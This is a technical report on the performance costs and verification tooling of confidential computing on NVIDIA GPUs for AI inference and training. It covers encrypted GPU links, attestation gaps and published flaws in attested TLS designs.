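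Verma and Drean, who also tested the B300 with vLLM 0.21 and 0.22 and the newer driver, provide some independent evidence of both problems. A command took 7.4 microseconds without protection and 26 with it, and copying tokens back could delay the scheduler. NVIDIA takes a similar view in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. It calls the delay in sending work to the GPU "often the larger factor" for AI models in use, but its list of fixes includes the worker thread for copies.

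Both causes probably contribute, in proportions that vary with the model, the batch size and the software. Researchers could test this by counting commands and timing copies in the same run, then removing one cause at a time. Confidential mode makes this harder because it disables many of the usual profiling tools.

### What the repairs recover

Turning off overlapped scheduling in vLLM takes one setting. Yin and Wang tried it with Qwen3.6-27B and 128 simultaneous requests.

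| Scheduling in vLLM | Without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapped (default) | 4,522 tokens/s | 3,550 tokens/s |
| One step at a time | 4,153 tokens/s | 4,104 tokens/s |

With the setting changed, protection reduced throughput by only about 1%. However, the protected server was still 9% slower than an unprotected server running its usual, faster overlapped schedule, and this is the more relevant figure for a developer deciding whether to switch protection on. When cached context was restored, the setting cut the wait for the first token from 935 to 413 milliseconds, close to the unprotected time.

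Yin and Wang also wrote a patch of about 30 lines that moves vLLM's waiting to a worker thread, much like the repair to SGLang. With 512 simultaneous requests, it raised throughput with protection on from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens a second, compared with 6,020 without protection. The patch therefore closed about half of the gap and brought throughput to 92% of normal, although they write in the abstract that it recovers up to 92% of the gap. They had to return the B300 before they could repeat the test, and a similar patch on an H200 gained only 6% to 7%.

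NVIDIA reported better results with a patched version of SGLang, with overheads of 1.0% to 7.5% for Qwen3.5-397B on B300 GPUs. The model is too large for one GPU, so these figures also include the overhead of traffic between GPUs. The results broadly support the claim that good software can keep the loss small. However, buyers should not rely only on the page's headline figure of 98% of normal performance, because several of the tested workloads fell below it.

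### How older GPUs compare

Most of the Blackwell evidence comes from companies that benefit if customers believe that protection adds little performance overhead, or that it adds little once an expert has tuned the software. Confidential.ai, Phala and Tinfoil, which is Verma and Drean's company, sell confidential computing, and NVIDIA sells the chips. The three smaller companies did publish large slowdowns on standard software as well as the improved results. Yin and Wang also published their raw data, though most of their B300 results come from single runs.

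Two studies of the H100 come from outside this group. In one, Chrapek and colleagues measured a performance loss of 4.4% to 7.5% using vLLM 0.8.5 and an AMD processor. The loss shrank as they increased the batch size and input length, and they attribute it to data transfers and the delay in sending commands.

In July 2026, Wang, Waqas and Smith of Anonym, part of Mozilla, reported larger losses on the same type of GPU in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. Using Google's cloud with an Intel processor, they found throughput gaps of 17.7% for Mistral-7B and 21.1% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. But they divided each gap by the protected throughput. The overheads are 15.0% and 17.5% if the gaps are divided by normal throughput, as in the other comparisons here.

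That is still at least twice what Chrapek and colleagues found. The two studies used different processors, clouds, models and request patterns, and Wang and colleagues did not profile the machine to find the cause. They did find that the larger model's throughput stopped rising at about 32 simultaneous requests with protection on, compared with about 40 with it off. A developer who tested only a lightly used server could therefore buy too few GPUs.

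*EnclaveX* reports larger throughput differences, of 35.0% to 62.8%, for an H200 running Llama 3.1 8B. The paper's figures for time per token suggest that these percentages are also relative to protected throughput. If so, the overhead was about 26% to 39%, and it fell as the batch size rose from 1 to 64.

| Study | GPU | Software | Model | Overhead on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | vLLM 0.8.5 | Llama2 7B | 4.4–7.5% |
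| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Not named | Mistral-7B, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 15.0%, 17.5% |
| *EnclaveX* | H200 | TensorRT-LLM 0.17 | Llama 3.1 8B | About 26–39%, recalculated |
| Verma and Drean | B300 | vLLM 0.22 | Gemma 4 31B | 11–22% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | vLLM 0.22 | Qwen3.5-9B | 33% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | SGLang 0.5.13 | Qwen3-8B | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | SGLang, patched | Qwen2.5-72B | Under 1% in the main test |
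| Yin and Wang | B300 | vLLM "latest" | Four models, heavy decoding | 13–28% |

The rows differ in almost everything besides the GPU, so they don't rank GPUs. Even on the same GPU, overhead can vary greatly with model size. Verma and Drean measured an overhead of 8% for Llama 3.1 8B on one H200 and 1% for Llama 3.3 70B. The results suggest that overhead often exceeds 10% for small models on standard software, and that keeping it in the low single digits usually requires a large model, adapted software or both.

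### Why faster GPUs can lose more

A faster GPU shortens the arithmetic but not the fixed delay each time data moves between the processor and GPU. Suppose a new GPU halved the 4.51-millisecond step in the example from Asad and Grunseid, while protection still added 2.27 milliseconds. Protection's share of the total step time would rise from about 33% to 50%. The protected server would be faster than before, but slower relative to an unprotected server with the same GPU.

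Yin and Wang found this pattern when they compared the B300 with the slower RTX Pro 6000. On the same workload, the overhead was about 26% on the B300 and 10% on the RTX Pro 6000. Protection lengthened the wait for restored context by 131% on the B300 and by 43% on the RTX Pro 6000. The B300 needed a newer version of vLLM, so some of the difference may come from software.

Verma and Drean found that protection made sending a command take 3.5 times as long on Blackwell, up from about 2.0 times on the earlier Hopper generation. Most of the added time came from preparation before encryption started. They could not explain the increase but expect that NVIDIA can reduce it.

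Some methods of speeding up a model increase the performance penalty. In speculative decoding, for example, the software guesses several tokens ahead and the model checks them together, which produces tokens faster but adds exchanges between the processor and the GPU. Verma and Drean report that this raised the penalty on one Blackwell GPU from 21–26% to about 70%. A developer may therefore need different settings for its protected and unprotected servers. It can also offset some of the penalty by using the faster GPU for larger models or batches, which take longer per step.

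### Trusted device connections

TDISP, the standard for admitting a device to a confidential virtual machine, should remove the staging buffer. The virtual machine first checks the GPU's identity and firmware. Hardware at each end then encrypts the connection, so the processor's cores no longer have to do it in software. According to Gu and colleagues, once the virtual machine has accepted the GPU, the GPU can read and write the virtual machine's private memory directly.

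AMD hardware normally blocks devices from reaching that memory. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's technology, describes how the company's version of trusted device connections lifts the block for an approved device. This eliminates the extra copies and the software encryption on that route. An auditor could use the processor's attestation to check whether the feature is present.

Direct access also carries a security risk. With a staging buffer, the GPU can read only what the driver places there. A GPU with direct access might reach other data in the virtual machine if its firmware had a serious flaw. An auditor already has to trust NVIDIA's firmware with the model and the test questions, and might then have to trust it with more of the processor's memory.

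The performance gain is still a forecast. *EnclaveX* reports that NVIDIA had yet to support these connections on its confidential GPUs. Asad and Grunseid wrote in June 2026 that the necessary hardware and driver support was not shipping for their B200 system. In October, *CVM-Store* (2026), a paper on a storage system for confidential virtual machines, said TDISP was not yet widely available commercially. Every part of the machine has to support TDISP, so an owner cannot add it to an existing server by updating only the GPU driver.

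How much speed TDISP recovers will depend partly on what causes the slowdown. If Yin and Wang are right, it should remove most of the loss, because copies would no longer need the staging buffer and could overlap with computation again. If commands are the main cause, the benefit is less certain, since Verma and Drean traced most of the delay they measured to preparation rather than encryption. Until someone measures a GPU that uses TDISP, developers would be wise to plan around patched software and large batches.

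## The cost of encrypting traffic between GPUs

The largest models do not fit on one GPU. A B200 has about 183 gigabytes of usable memory, and Qwen3.5-397B needs roughly 400 gigabytes for its weights alone, even at one byte per parameter. Developers split such models over several GPUs, which exchange intermediate results. In NVIDIA's servers, this traffic travels over NVLink, a fast connection between GPUs that bypasses the CPU. Someone who tapped NVLink might learn about users' prompts or, during training, the weights, so full protection requires encrypting NVLink traffic too.

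### How the split sets the traffic

The amount of traffic depends on how the developer divides the work. Large systems usually combine several of these methods.

| Method | What each GPU holds | Exchange during inference | Exchange during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of every layer | Partial results at every layer | The same, forwards and backwards through the model |
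| Expert parallelism | Some experts of a mixture-of-experts model | Tokens sent to the chosen experts and back | The same, forwards and backwards |
| Pipeline parallelism | A block of consecutive layers | Results passed from one block to the next | The same, forwards and backwards |
| Data parallelism | A copy of the whole model | None | Corrections to all the weights at every step |

Tensor parallelism depends the most on communication between GPUs during inference. Each GPU calculates part of a layer, and the GPUs must add their partial results together before any can start the next layer. They repeat this operation, called an all-reduce, at every layer for each token the model produces. Data parallelism needs no exchange during inference because each copy of the model answers different requests. In training, each copy learns from different examples, so the GPUs use an all-reduce to combine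 their gradients, the corrections that each copy has calculated for the weights.

### Hopper's unencrypted links

NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs do not encrypt the traffic they send each other over NVLink. Their multi-GPU mode, Protected PCIe, gives one virtual machine a whole server with eight GPUs and four NVSwitches, the chips that route this traffic. NVIDIA supports no other arrangement in this mode.

A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, says that leaving traffic between GPUs unencrypted explicitly trades security for performance to meet customer demand. The reply acknowledges that a physical attacker could read the traffic. The attacker would need an analyser for NVIDIA's proprietary protocol, would probably have to modify the circuit board, and might disturb the signal enough for the user to notice. These obstacles would stop most intruders,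 but not necessarily a developer working on its own server.

In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated the overhead of encrypting traffic between GPUs. NVIDIA had not released a driver for this, so the team wrote its own encryption programs and ran them on the GPUs during training. They used data parallelism, with the GPUs combining their gradients by ring all-reduce. Each GPU passes a piece of its gradients to the next GPU in the ring, which adds its own and passes the sum on. Once the sums are complete, the GPUs pass them round the ring again so that each has a full set.

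With *n* GPUs, each half of this process takes *n* − 1 rounds, and in every round each GPU encrypts one piece and decrypts another:

encryptions and decryptions per GPU = 4 × (*n* − 1) × number of all-reduces

ResNet-50, a small image model, needed 5 all-reduces per training step, or 60 of these operations on four GPUs. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model, needed 142 all-reduces, or 1,704 operations. Training software normally starts many small all-reduces early so they overlap with calculation, but here each one added another round of encryption.

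| GPUs | Average slowdown factor, six models | GPT-2 XL, default settings | GPT-2 XL, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.68 | 41.64 | 3.03 |
| 8 | 16 | 81.8 | Not reported |

The tuning combined gradients into larger transfers, of about 430 megabytes instead of 44, which cut the number of transfers from 145 to 9. The tuned result of 3.03 may be too favourable, because Lee and colleagues also write that tuning made the protected run 7.31 times faster, which would reduce 41.64 only to about 5.7.

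These figures don't describe any product on sale, because the team's encryption ran on the GPU's general circuits instead of dedicated hardware. Its performance was within 16% of a real H100 in confidential mode on every model, but that check used one GPU, so it could not cover traffic between GPUs. Memory limits also forced the team to train GPT-2 XL on one example per GPU at a time, which left very little computation relative to communication. The study is better evidence that many small encrypted messages add a lot of overhead than of how much encryption slows a current server.

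### Encrypted NVLink on Blackwell

Blackwell encrypts NVLink for up to eight GPUs in one confidential virtual machine, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur. A reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, another thread on NVIDIA's forum, says performance "will not degrade" because the links have their own encryption hardware, which works at or near full speed. The software arrived after the chips, and one user in the thread at first found no NVLink in an eight-GPU confidential virtual machine but later confirmed that it worked with NVIDIA's 590 driver.

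Measurements of the links between GPUs show some performance loss. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid compared four B200s with protection on and off.

| Measurement | Without protection | With protection | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads by the copy engines | 9,170 GB/s | 8,070 GB/s | -12% |
| Writes by the copy engines | 9,292 GB/s | 8,278 GB/s | -11% |
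| Reads by the arithmetic circuits | 9,388 GB/s | 7,693 GB/s | -18% |
| Writes by the arithmetic circuits | 8,591 GB/s | 7,017 GB/s | -18% |
| All-reduce | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | -15.7% |
| All-to-all | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | -12.8% |
| Delay for a small write | 3.7 microseconds | 14.5 microseconds | 3.9 times as long |

An all-to-all is the exchange that sends tokens to their experts. Asad and Grunseid report a 10% loss for both the all-reduce and the all-to-all, and conclude that group operations hide some of the encryption overhead. But their bandwidth figures give the higher losses shown here, so the all-reduce lost a larger share of its bandwidth than a plain copy by the copy engines.

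Encryption may not be the only cause of the slowdown. Confidential mode also blocks multicast, in which an NVSwitch sends one message to several GPUs at once, so some software has to use a slower method. Asad and Grunseid also found that the processor's commands to the GPU took longer on a larger machine, at about 31 microseconds per command with eight protected GPUs compared with 15.7 with one.

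### Inference on four and eight GPUs

Most of Asad and Grunseid's multi-GPU inference tests used MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion parameters, each compressed to 4 bits. They ran it on their patched version of SGLang, so the results exclude most of the single-GPU losses that the patches repair.

Their most reliable result comes from a test they ran five times in each mode, with 1,024-token prompts, 2,048-token answers and 32 simultaneous requests. With tensor parallelism over eight GPUs, the overhead was 3.6% in one session and 2.8% in another. Over four GPUs it was 1.5%, because fewer GPUs took part in each all-reduce.

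Four GPUs also delivered about 94% of the throughput of eight, so running one copy of the model on eight was inefficient with or without protection. An operator with eight GPUs would probably do better to run two copies. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights take up about 115 gigabytes, which should fit on a single B200. A model that needs eight GPUs might have a different overhead.

Answer length had a large effect. The last column below shows how many seconds protection added, calculated by dividing the tokens in 32 answers by the throughput.

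| Answer length | Without protection | With protection | Overhead | Time added per 32 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 1,701 tokens/s | 1,456 tokens/s | 14.4% | 0.81 s |
| 512 tokens | 2,301 tokens/s | 2,068 tokens/s | 10.1% | 0.80 s |
| 1,024 tokens | 2,551 tokens/s | 2,372 tokens/s | 7.0% | 0.97 s |
| 2,048 tokens, one run | 2,531 tokens/s | 2,504 tokens/s | 1.1% | 0.28 s |
| 2,048 tokens, repeated runs | 2,582–2,586 tokens/s | 2,493–2,510 tokens/s | 2.8–3.6% | 0.73–0.95 s |

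The overhead probably falls less steeply with answer length than the single run at 2,048 tokens suggests, because the repeated runs put it at about 3%. If the repeated runs replace the single one, protection added 0.7 to 1.0 seconds at every answer length. A chat service that gives long answers spreads that time over many tokens, but an auditor who needs only a one-word or one-letter answer should expect an overhead nearer 14%, or more.

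Asad and Grunseid attribute this fixed overhead to how a model reads a prompt. The model processes all the input tokens together, so the GPUs exchange a lot of data at each layer, whereas they exchange only one token's results per request when it writes the answer. This explanation is hard to reconcile with another of their tests, in which they ran the same model on eight GPUs with 16 simultaneous requests and prompts of 32,768 tokens and found no measurable overhead. If the overhead had grown in proportion to the input, protection would have added more than 10 seconds to a batch that took about 28 seconds. A fixed overhead per request that doesn't depend on prompt length fits both results better.

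The overhead rose with the number of simultaneous requests, whereas on one GPU it usually falls. It was about zero for one to eight requests, 3.4% for 16, and 5.4% for both 64 and 128. NVIDIA found a similar rise for Qwen3.5-397B on B300s. With 1,024-token prompts, the overhead rose from 2.0% at four requests to 7.5% at 128, then fell to 4.6% at 256. With 8,192-token prompts, it never exceeded 3.6%.

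### Long prompts and the choice of split

Asad and Grunseid advise operators who handle long prompts to avoid tensor parallelism where they can. They base this on tests of two models, each handling 32 simultaneous requests with 256-token answers. MiniMax-M2.7 ran on four GPUs and used tensor parallelism across pairs of GPUs for its attention layers. Qwen3.5-397B ran on eight GPUs with only data and expert parallelism.

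| Prompt length | MiniMax-M2.7, with tensor parallelism | Qwen3.5-397B, without |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 9.0% | 11.1% |
| 8,000 tokens | 12.6% | 8.3% |
| 16,000 tokens | 11.4% | 2.2% |
| 32,000 tokens | 14.5% | 1.9% |

With tensor parallelism, the GPUs exchange more encrypted data at every attention layer as the prompt gets longer. Without it, they still exchange tokens between experts, but attention time grows faster than that traffic, so encryption takes a smaller share of the total time.

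The comparison is only weak evidence that the split caused the difference, because the models, their compression and the number of GPUs also differed. The eight-GPU test of MiniMax-M2.7 also used tensor parallelism and showed no overhead at 32,768 tokens, although its answers were eight times as long and it used different scheduling settings. Running one model both ways on the same GPUs would show whether the split causes the difference. Until someone does that, operators should test the split they plan to use with prompts and answers of realistic length.

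### Training on one server

Training moves more data between GPUs than inference does, and it loses more performance to encryption. Asad and Grunseid trained two of their own models on eight B200s, one dense model with 41 billion parameters and one mixture-of-experts model with about 43 billion.

| Model and number format | Split | Step without protection | Step with protection | Slowdown factor | Overhead |
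|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 16-bit | Tensor parallelism | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 1.13 | 11.7% |
| Dense, 8-bit | Tensor parallelism | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 1.24 | 19.4% |
| Mixture of experts | Expert parallelism | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 1.11 | 10.0% |

These factors are far lower than those Lee and colleagues reported, mainly because Blackwell has encryption hardware in its links. The two studies also trained different models and split them differently, so the ratio between their results does not measure the improvement between GPU generations.

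Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole loss to encrypting traffic between GPUs. This is plausible for the 16-bit and mixture-of-experts runs, since protection barely affects calculation. Their explanation for the 8-bit run is less convincing. They argue that 8-bit arithmetic shortens each step, so communication takes up a larger share of it, but without protection the 8-bit step took longer than the 16-bit one.

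The measured loss of bandwidth is also too small to explain all of the 8-bit slowdown. At the speeds measured on four GPUs, a step made up entirely of all-reduces would take about 19% longer, but the 8-bit step took 24% longer. Delays on small messages or slower commands may account for the rest. Asad and Grunseid recommend 16-bit training in confidential mode, and their figures support this whatever the cause.

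### What protection adds to a training bill

In their summary, Asad and Grunseid put the extra time for confidential training at 10% to 13%, leaving out the 8-bit run. A developer that rents GPUs by the hour would therefore pay 10% to 13% more for the same training run.

| Extra time | Added to a $100 million compute bill | Added to a $1 billion compute bill | Added to a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
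| 10% | $10 million | $100 million | 9 days |
| 13% | $13 million | $130 million | 12 days |
| 24%, as in the 8-bit test | $24 million | $240 million | 22 days |

A developer that had to finish on schedule could instead use about 13% more GPUs, if it could get them and divide the work evenly among them. If protection reduced throughput by 13%, rather than adding 13% to the running time, the same work would take 15% longer and add $149 million to the larger bill.

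These costs would not deter a developer with strong reasons to protect its weights, but they might well make it resist a rule requiring confidential mode throughout training. A rule covering only tests on a finished model would cost much less, because the tests use a tiny fraction of the computation that training does and inference usually has a lower overhead.

### Beyond one server

The estimate for a large training run depends on measurements from a single server. Published tests of encrypted NVLink appear to cover at most eight GPUs, while developers train frontier models on many thousands. For comparison, NVIDIA and the Japanese company Noetra plan a single site with 27,500 of NVIDIA's newer Rubin GPUs.

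Servers normally exchange data through RDMA, which lets a network card read a GPU's memory directly. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks this completely. The data must instead go from the GPU to its own server's processor, across the network to the other server's processor, and then to the second GPU. It passes through the encrypted staging buffers at both ends, at roughly 10 gigabytes a second for each GPU. Lee and colleagues also expected the processors' encryption to become the main bottleneck beyond eight GPUs, but neither team measured this.

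If a developer trained the 41-billion-parameter dense model on many servers, with a copy on each, every GPU would hold an eighth of the gradients, or about 10 gigabytes at 16 bits. It would send and receive almost twice that in a ring all-reduce. At 10 gigabytes a second, the exchange would take roughly 2 seconds, even if data moved in both directions at once and the network caused no delay. That would add another 13% to the protected step of 15.8 seconds, unless the software could overlap the exchange with calculation, which is harder in confidential mode. The 10% to 13% estimate is therefore more likely to be too low than too high for a run on many servers.

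The same restriction affects large inference services. Some operators use one group of GPUs to process prompts and another to generate answers, and copy the model's stored results from the first group to the second. The copying usually relies on RDMA, so Asad and Grunseid expect this setup to be harder to run in confidential mode, but did not test it.

NVIDIA's next generation should delay the problem by enlarging the group of GPUs that share encrypted NVLink. NVIDIA describes its Vera Rubin NVL72 as a single protected area of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs with "near-native performance", but gives no measurements. Faster links alone may not reduce the overhead, because according to VentureBeat, Rubin has twice Blackwell's NVLink bandwidth per GPU but 2.5 times its speed at 4-bit arithmetic. A run on thousands of GPUs would still have to send data between racks.

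NVIDIA now offers a version called Confidential Bare-Metal, in which an AI company takes over dedicated servers and checks them itself. It is meant to keep the servers' owner out, so it would be less useful to someone auditing the AI company.

### A network the tenant cannot verify

On a server with eight B300s, several customers can share the NVSwitches, each with its own group of GPUs. The operator runs a program called Fabric Manager, which sets up these groups before a customer's confidential virtual machine starts. Yin and Wang found that the program offered 15 fixed groups, of one, two, four or eight GPUs, and took 10 to 20 seconds to set up or remove one. A customer that wanted six GPUs in one protected group would have to take all eight.

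The GPU groups worked in the tests that Yin and Wang completed. Two GPUs in one confidential virtual machine exchanged data at 510 gigabytes a second, about 45 times the speed of a protected transfer from the processor. Two customers with two GPUs each could run at the same time, and each saw only its own GPUs. They did not compare NVLink speeds with protection on and off. A fault in Fabric Manager's stored settings prevented the eight-GPU test.

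The customer can check the processor's attestation, the report from each GPU, and whether the network appears healthy from inside the virtual machine. But it cannot check which version of Fabric Manager set up the network, how the operator configured it, or the NVSwitch routing tables that determine where the data goes. Yin and Wang call this an attestation gap. The customer has to trust the operator about these things, even if every signature from Intel and NVIDIA is valid.

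They do not demonstrate an attack. Encryption should stop an operator who redirects the traffic from reading it, but the operator might still disrupt the job or learn how much data the GPUs exchange. In an audit, the developer itself might be running Fabric Manager.

Hopper's multi-GPU mode has the opposite weakness, because it assigns the NVSwitches to the customer's virtual machine along with the GPUs but leaves the traffic unencrypted. Yin and Wang suggest that operators could run Fabric Manager in a separate virtual machine with its own attestation, and that the routing tables could be signed. Either change would give the auditor another set of software and reference values to check.

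## Immature tools for running and checking protected workloads

Operators need tools to keep a protected workload running fast, and verifiers need tools to check its attestations. Both are less developed than their equivalents for ordinary servers. Suppliers will probably close many of these gaps, but NVIDIA left some on purpose because attackers could also use tools that let engineers see what a GPU is doing.

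### Working without the usual profiler

Engineers normally find slow code with a profiler, a program that records how long the GPU spends on each calculation. NVIDIA's profiler, Nsight Systems, still starts in confidential mode but switches off GPU tracing to avoid leaking protected data, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. Engineers can still trace the CPU's commands, sample its activity and measure total throughput, but they have to use this data to infer what happened inside the GPU.

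NVIDIA also restricts CUDA events, the markers that programs use to time work on the GPU, because precise timings could reveal something about the data. A program can still request a timing, but Asad and Grunseid warn that the result can even be negative. Because the timings are unreliable, a serving program that automatically tunes itself by timing several versions of a calculation and keeping the fastest may choose a slow one.

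Asad and Grunseid timed individual commands by putting the GPU into a debug mode that slowed the work, so they used those runs only to find where the time went and measured throughput separately. Developers can similarly study a program with non-sensitive test data in NVIDIA's developer mode, which keeps the performance counters available, before they move it to full confidential mode.

### How measurements go wrong

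In one early run, Asad and Grunseid measured 16% overhead for a workload whose true overhead was 2%. Earlier programs had left the protected GPU in a stale state, in which it appeared fully busy and drew more power but produced fewer tokens. Asad and Grunseid advise rebooting between runs, and they took all their published measurements after a clean start.

A developer who believed the first figure would have planned for about 19% more GPUs to make up for protection, when about 2% more would have been enough. Power use can help reveal this error, because a GPU slowed by protection itself usually draws less power, not more.

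Smaller errors also matter when the overhead is only a few percent. Single runs in the same study varied by about two percentage points, so one run can't reliably distinguish an overhead of 1% from one of 3%. The paper also gives two speeds for protected transfers to the GPU, about 10 gigabytes a second in one test and 3.5 in a later passage, without explaining the difference. The lower figure may refer to transfers using pinned memory, which Verma and Drean found could be that slow in confidential mode.

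### Which fixes have reached standard releases

Standard releases of vLLM and SGLang let operators record commands in advance and turn off overlapped scheduling. In June 2026, neither release yet included the main fix, a worker thread that waits for copies, so Asad and Grunseid tested their patches in a separate branch of SGLang. For servers with several GPUs, the patches also restored a combined operation that SGLang had disabled because confidential mode blocks multicast.

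According to the paper, the developers of both programs had begun work on similar patches. Those projects reported overheads of 40% to 87% on busy servers without the worker thread. An operator who runs an unmodified standard release may therefore blame the hardware for a performance loss that comes mostly from software. This gap should close as the patches reach standard releases, but operators will still have to test each new version without a full profiler.

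### Making a fingerprint that others can check

Verification begins before any machine starts, with a reproducible build of the approved software. Reproducible builds were still a challenge for Meta's Private Processing service in April 2026, according to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026).

The fingerprint also has to cover everything that can change how the software behaves. Trail of Bits found that Meta's system loaded some configuration files after the hardware had taken the fingerprint. A malicious insider could have used them to run extra code that copied users' messages without invalidating the attestation. Meta now restricts what those files may contain.

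The fingerprint also left out tables that describe the machine's hardware to the operating system. False entries could have given the host access to protected memory. Meta wrote a new start-up program that checks the tables, so any tampering now changes the fingerprint.

People can also interfere after the machine has started. Many cloud services manage their applications with Kubernetes. *EnclaveX* points out that Kubernetes administrators can normally open a command session inside a confidential virtual machine and read its data. If the developer in the audit example ran Kubernetes, the developer's staff might be able to enter the machine that held the auditor's questions. *EnclaveX* describes a system that releases keys only to an attested application and prevents administrators from copying its memory. The team measured no overhead beyond that of an ordinary confidential virtual machine.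 Some team members work for Scontain, whose technology the system uses.

### Publishing the reference values

Users need to know that the operator has shown everyone the same list of approved fingerprints. Otherwise, the operator could publish a clean version for reviewers and give selected users the fingerprint of an altered one. Public logs make this substitution harder to hide.

Cloudflare keeps a log of signed software images and hashes of language model prompts for Meta's service, according to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025). Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes how the user's device checks the attestation against a third party's record before it sends any messages.

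Apple publishes every production build of Private Cloud Compute in such a log, and its devices will not connect to servers whose fingerprints are not there. The security blog Unmitigated Risk praises this but argues that attestation infrastructure in general "does not work at scale". Apple controls the software on both the phones and the servers and can update them together, which most verifiers cannot do. An auditor has to keep up with software that the developer, NVIDIA and the processor's manufacturer change on their own schedules.

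### How one driver update can mislead an auditor

Suppose the auditor approves the developer's machine and saves the reference values for its current GPU driver. NVIDIA then releases a driver that fixes a security flaw, and the developer installs it. The machine is now safer, but the auditor's software rejects it because its GPU report no longer matches the saved values.

The auditor could avoid this by downloading reference values for each check. But NVIDIA supplies values for whichever driver version the GPU reports, so a machine still running the old driver would match the old values. It would pass despite the driver's known flaw, unless NVIDIA had revoked that version or the auditor had set a higher minimum version.

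The update can also change the processor's attestation, because the driver runs inside the confidential virtual machine. If the driver is part of the measured software image, whoever publishes the auditor's test program has to rebuild the image, let reviewers reproduce it and publish a new fingerprint, which NVIDIA cannot supply. Until then, the auditor might have current values for the GPU but not for the virtual machine.

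A sensible policy would accept both the old and new versions for a fixed period, then refuse the old one. Choosing the length of that period takes judgement, because legitimate machines would fail verification if it ended before their owners had tested the update, but a longer period would give attackers more time to exploit a published flaw.

The verifier also needs a trustworthy way to tell which firmware version a machine is running. Before Meta's fix, WhatsApp accepted the security patch level that AMD's firmware reported about itself. According to Trail of Bits, an attacker who controlled old firmware could have claimed that it was up to date. WhatsApp now takes the patch level from a certificate signed by AMD and compares it with minimum levels written into the app. To raise those minimums, Meta presumably has to update the app on users' phones.

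### Tying the attestation to the connection

An auditor who has verified a machine still needs to know that the test questions will go to that machine. Most secure internet connections use a protocol called TLS. They begin with a handshake, in which the two sides agree on encryption keys and the server normally proves its identity. Attested TLS adds an attestation to the handshake.

In Meta's original design, the attestation contained nothing unique to the connection. According to Trail of Bits, an attacker who broke into one TEE and copied its attestation and keys could have reused them indefinitely on a false server. Meta responded by adding a random number that the user's device chooses for each connection, which Trail of Bits considers enough to stop reuse. Sardar (2026) disagrees in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, because Meta relies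 on TLS's own random number rather than one reserved for attestation.

Muhammad Usama Sardar, a researcher at TU Dresden, has led two formal studies of attested TLS using ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for possible attacks. The first, *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026), examined Intel's RA-TLS and a draft internet standard. Neither verified which server the client had reached, so an attacker could divert a connection to any TEE running the same software. A developer could exploit this by breaking the protection on a second machine and then running the auditor's published test program there.

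The second study looked for relay attacks, in which an attacker passes off a genuine attestation from one machine as coming from another. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) describe its model in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*. The model started from a version of the draft standard with the diversion problem already repaired, and covered the current version of TLS, with a server that attests and a client that does not. They tested seven ways of linking the attestation to the connection during the handshake.

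The model checked for links to three secrets that TLS produces in sequence. The last matters most to the auditor because it encrypts the test questions.

| Design | Linked to the first shared secret | Linked to the handshake key | Linked to the key that encrypts data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four designs, including those of Meta, Cocos AI and Edgeless Systems | No | No | No |
| Three designs that use a value TLS derives early in the handshake | Yes | No | No |
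| The team's proposed repair | Yes | Yes | No |

In March, Sardar had written that every design failed even the first test. The later results are slightly more favourable, but they don't change the main conclusion, since none of the seven designs prevented relay attacks. These attacks are possible because the machine attests before the key that encrypts the data exists.

Sardar (2026), in *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS*, compared the three points at which a machine can attest:

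| When the machine attests | Known attacks in April 2026 | Changes to TLS itself |
|---|---|---|
| Before the handshake | Reuse of old attestations, and diversion | None |
| During the handshake | Diversion and relay | Extensive |
| After the handshake | None known | None |

Sardar recommends attesting after the handshake. A long audit would need repeated attestations on the same connection anyway, so an extra one during the handshake adds complexity for little benefit. But he is an author of the leading proposal for attesting afterwards, and its formal analysis was still under way, so the lack of known flaws is weaker evidence of security than a proof would be.

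### Responses from vendors and the IETF

The studies tested the logic of the protocols, not how easily someone could attack each product. Several vendors nevertheless accepted the result. Their responses up to 5 September come from a later version of the paper by Sardar and colleagues:

| Product | Response |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI, a platform for joint computing on private data | Accepted the finding in February, then published one high-severity notice in March and two critical ones in August |
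| Privasys, which makes software for attested connections | Accepted the finding in July and published five high-severity notices in September |
| Edgeless Systems' Contrast | Published a high-severity notice in July |
| Sample code from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group | Declared vulnerable and archived in July |
| Meta's Private Processing | No acknowledgement listed under Meta's name |

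The evidence about Meta is weaker than the evidence about Cocos AI. Sardar and colleagues list both under the same CVE, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10, but the title of OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) names only Cocos AI. For Meta's design, they cite the company's technical white paper, and Meta may have changed its system since publishing it.

In *TLS and TEEs*, Cocos AI's developers Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina accept that nothing in their protocol firmly ties the attestation to the connection. They point out that an attacker would first have to extract a private key from the TEE, but concede that researchers have extracted secrets from TEEs before. Sardar describes Meta's design as using a different kind of link, so the same argument may not apply to it. The CVE record lists no complete workaround but recommends current firmware and stricter attestation policies.

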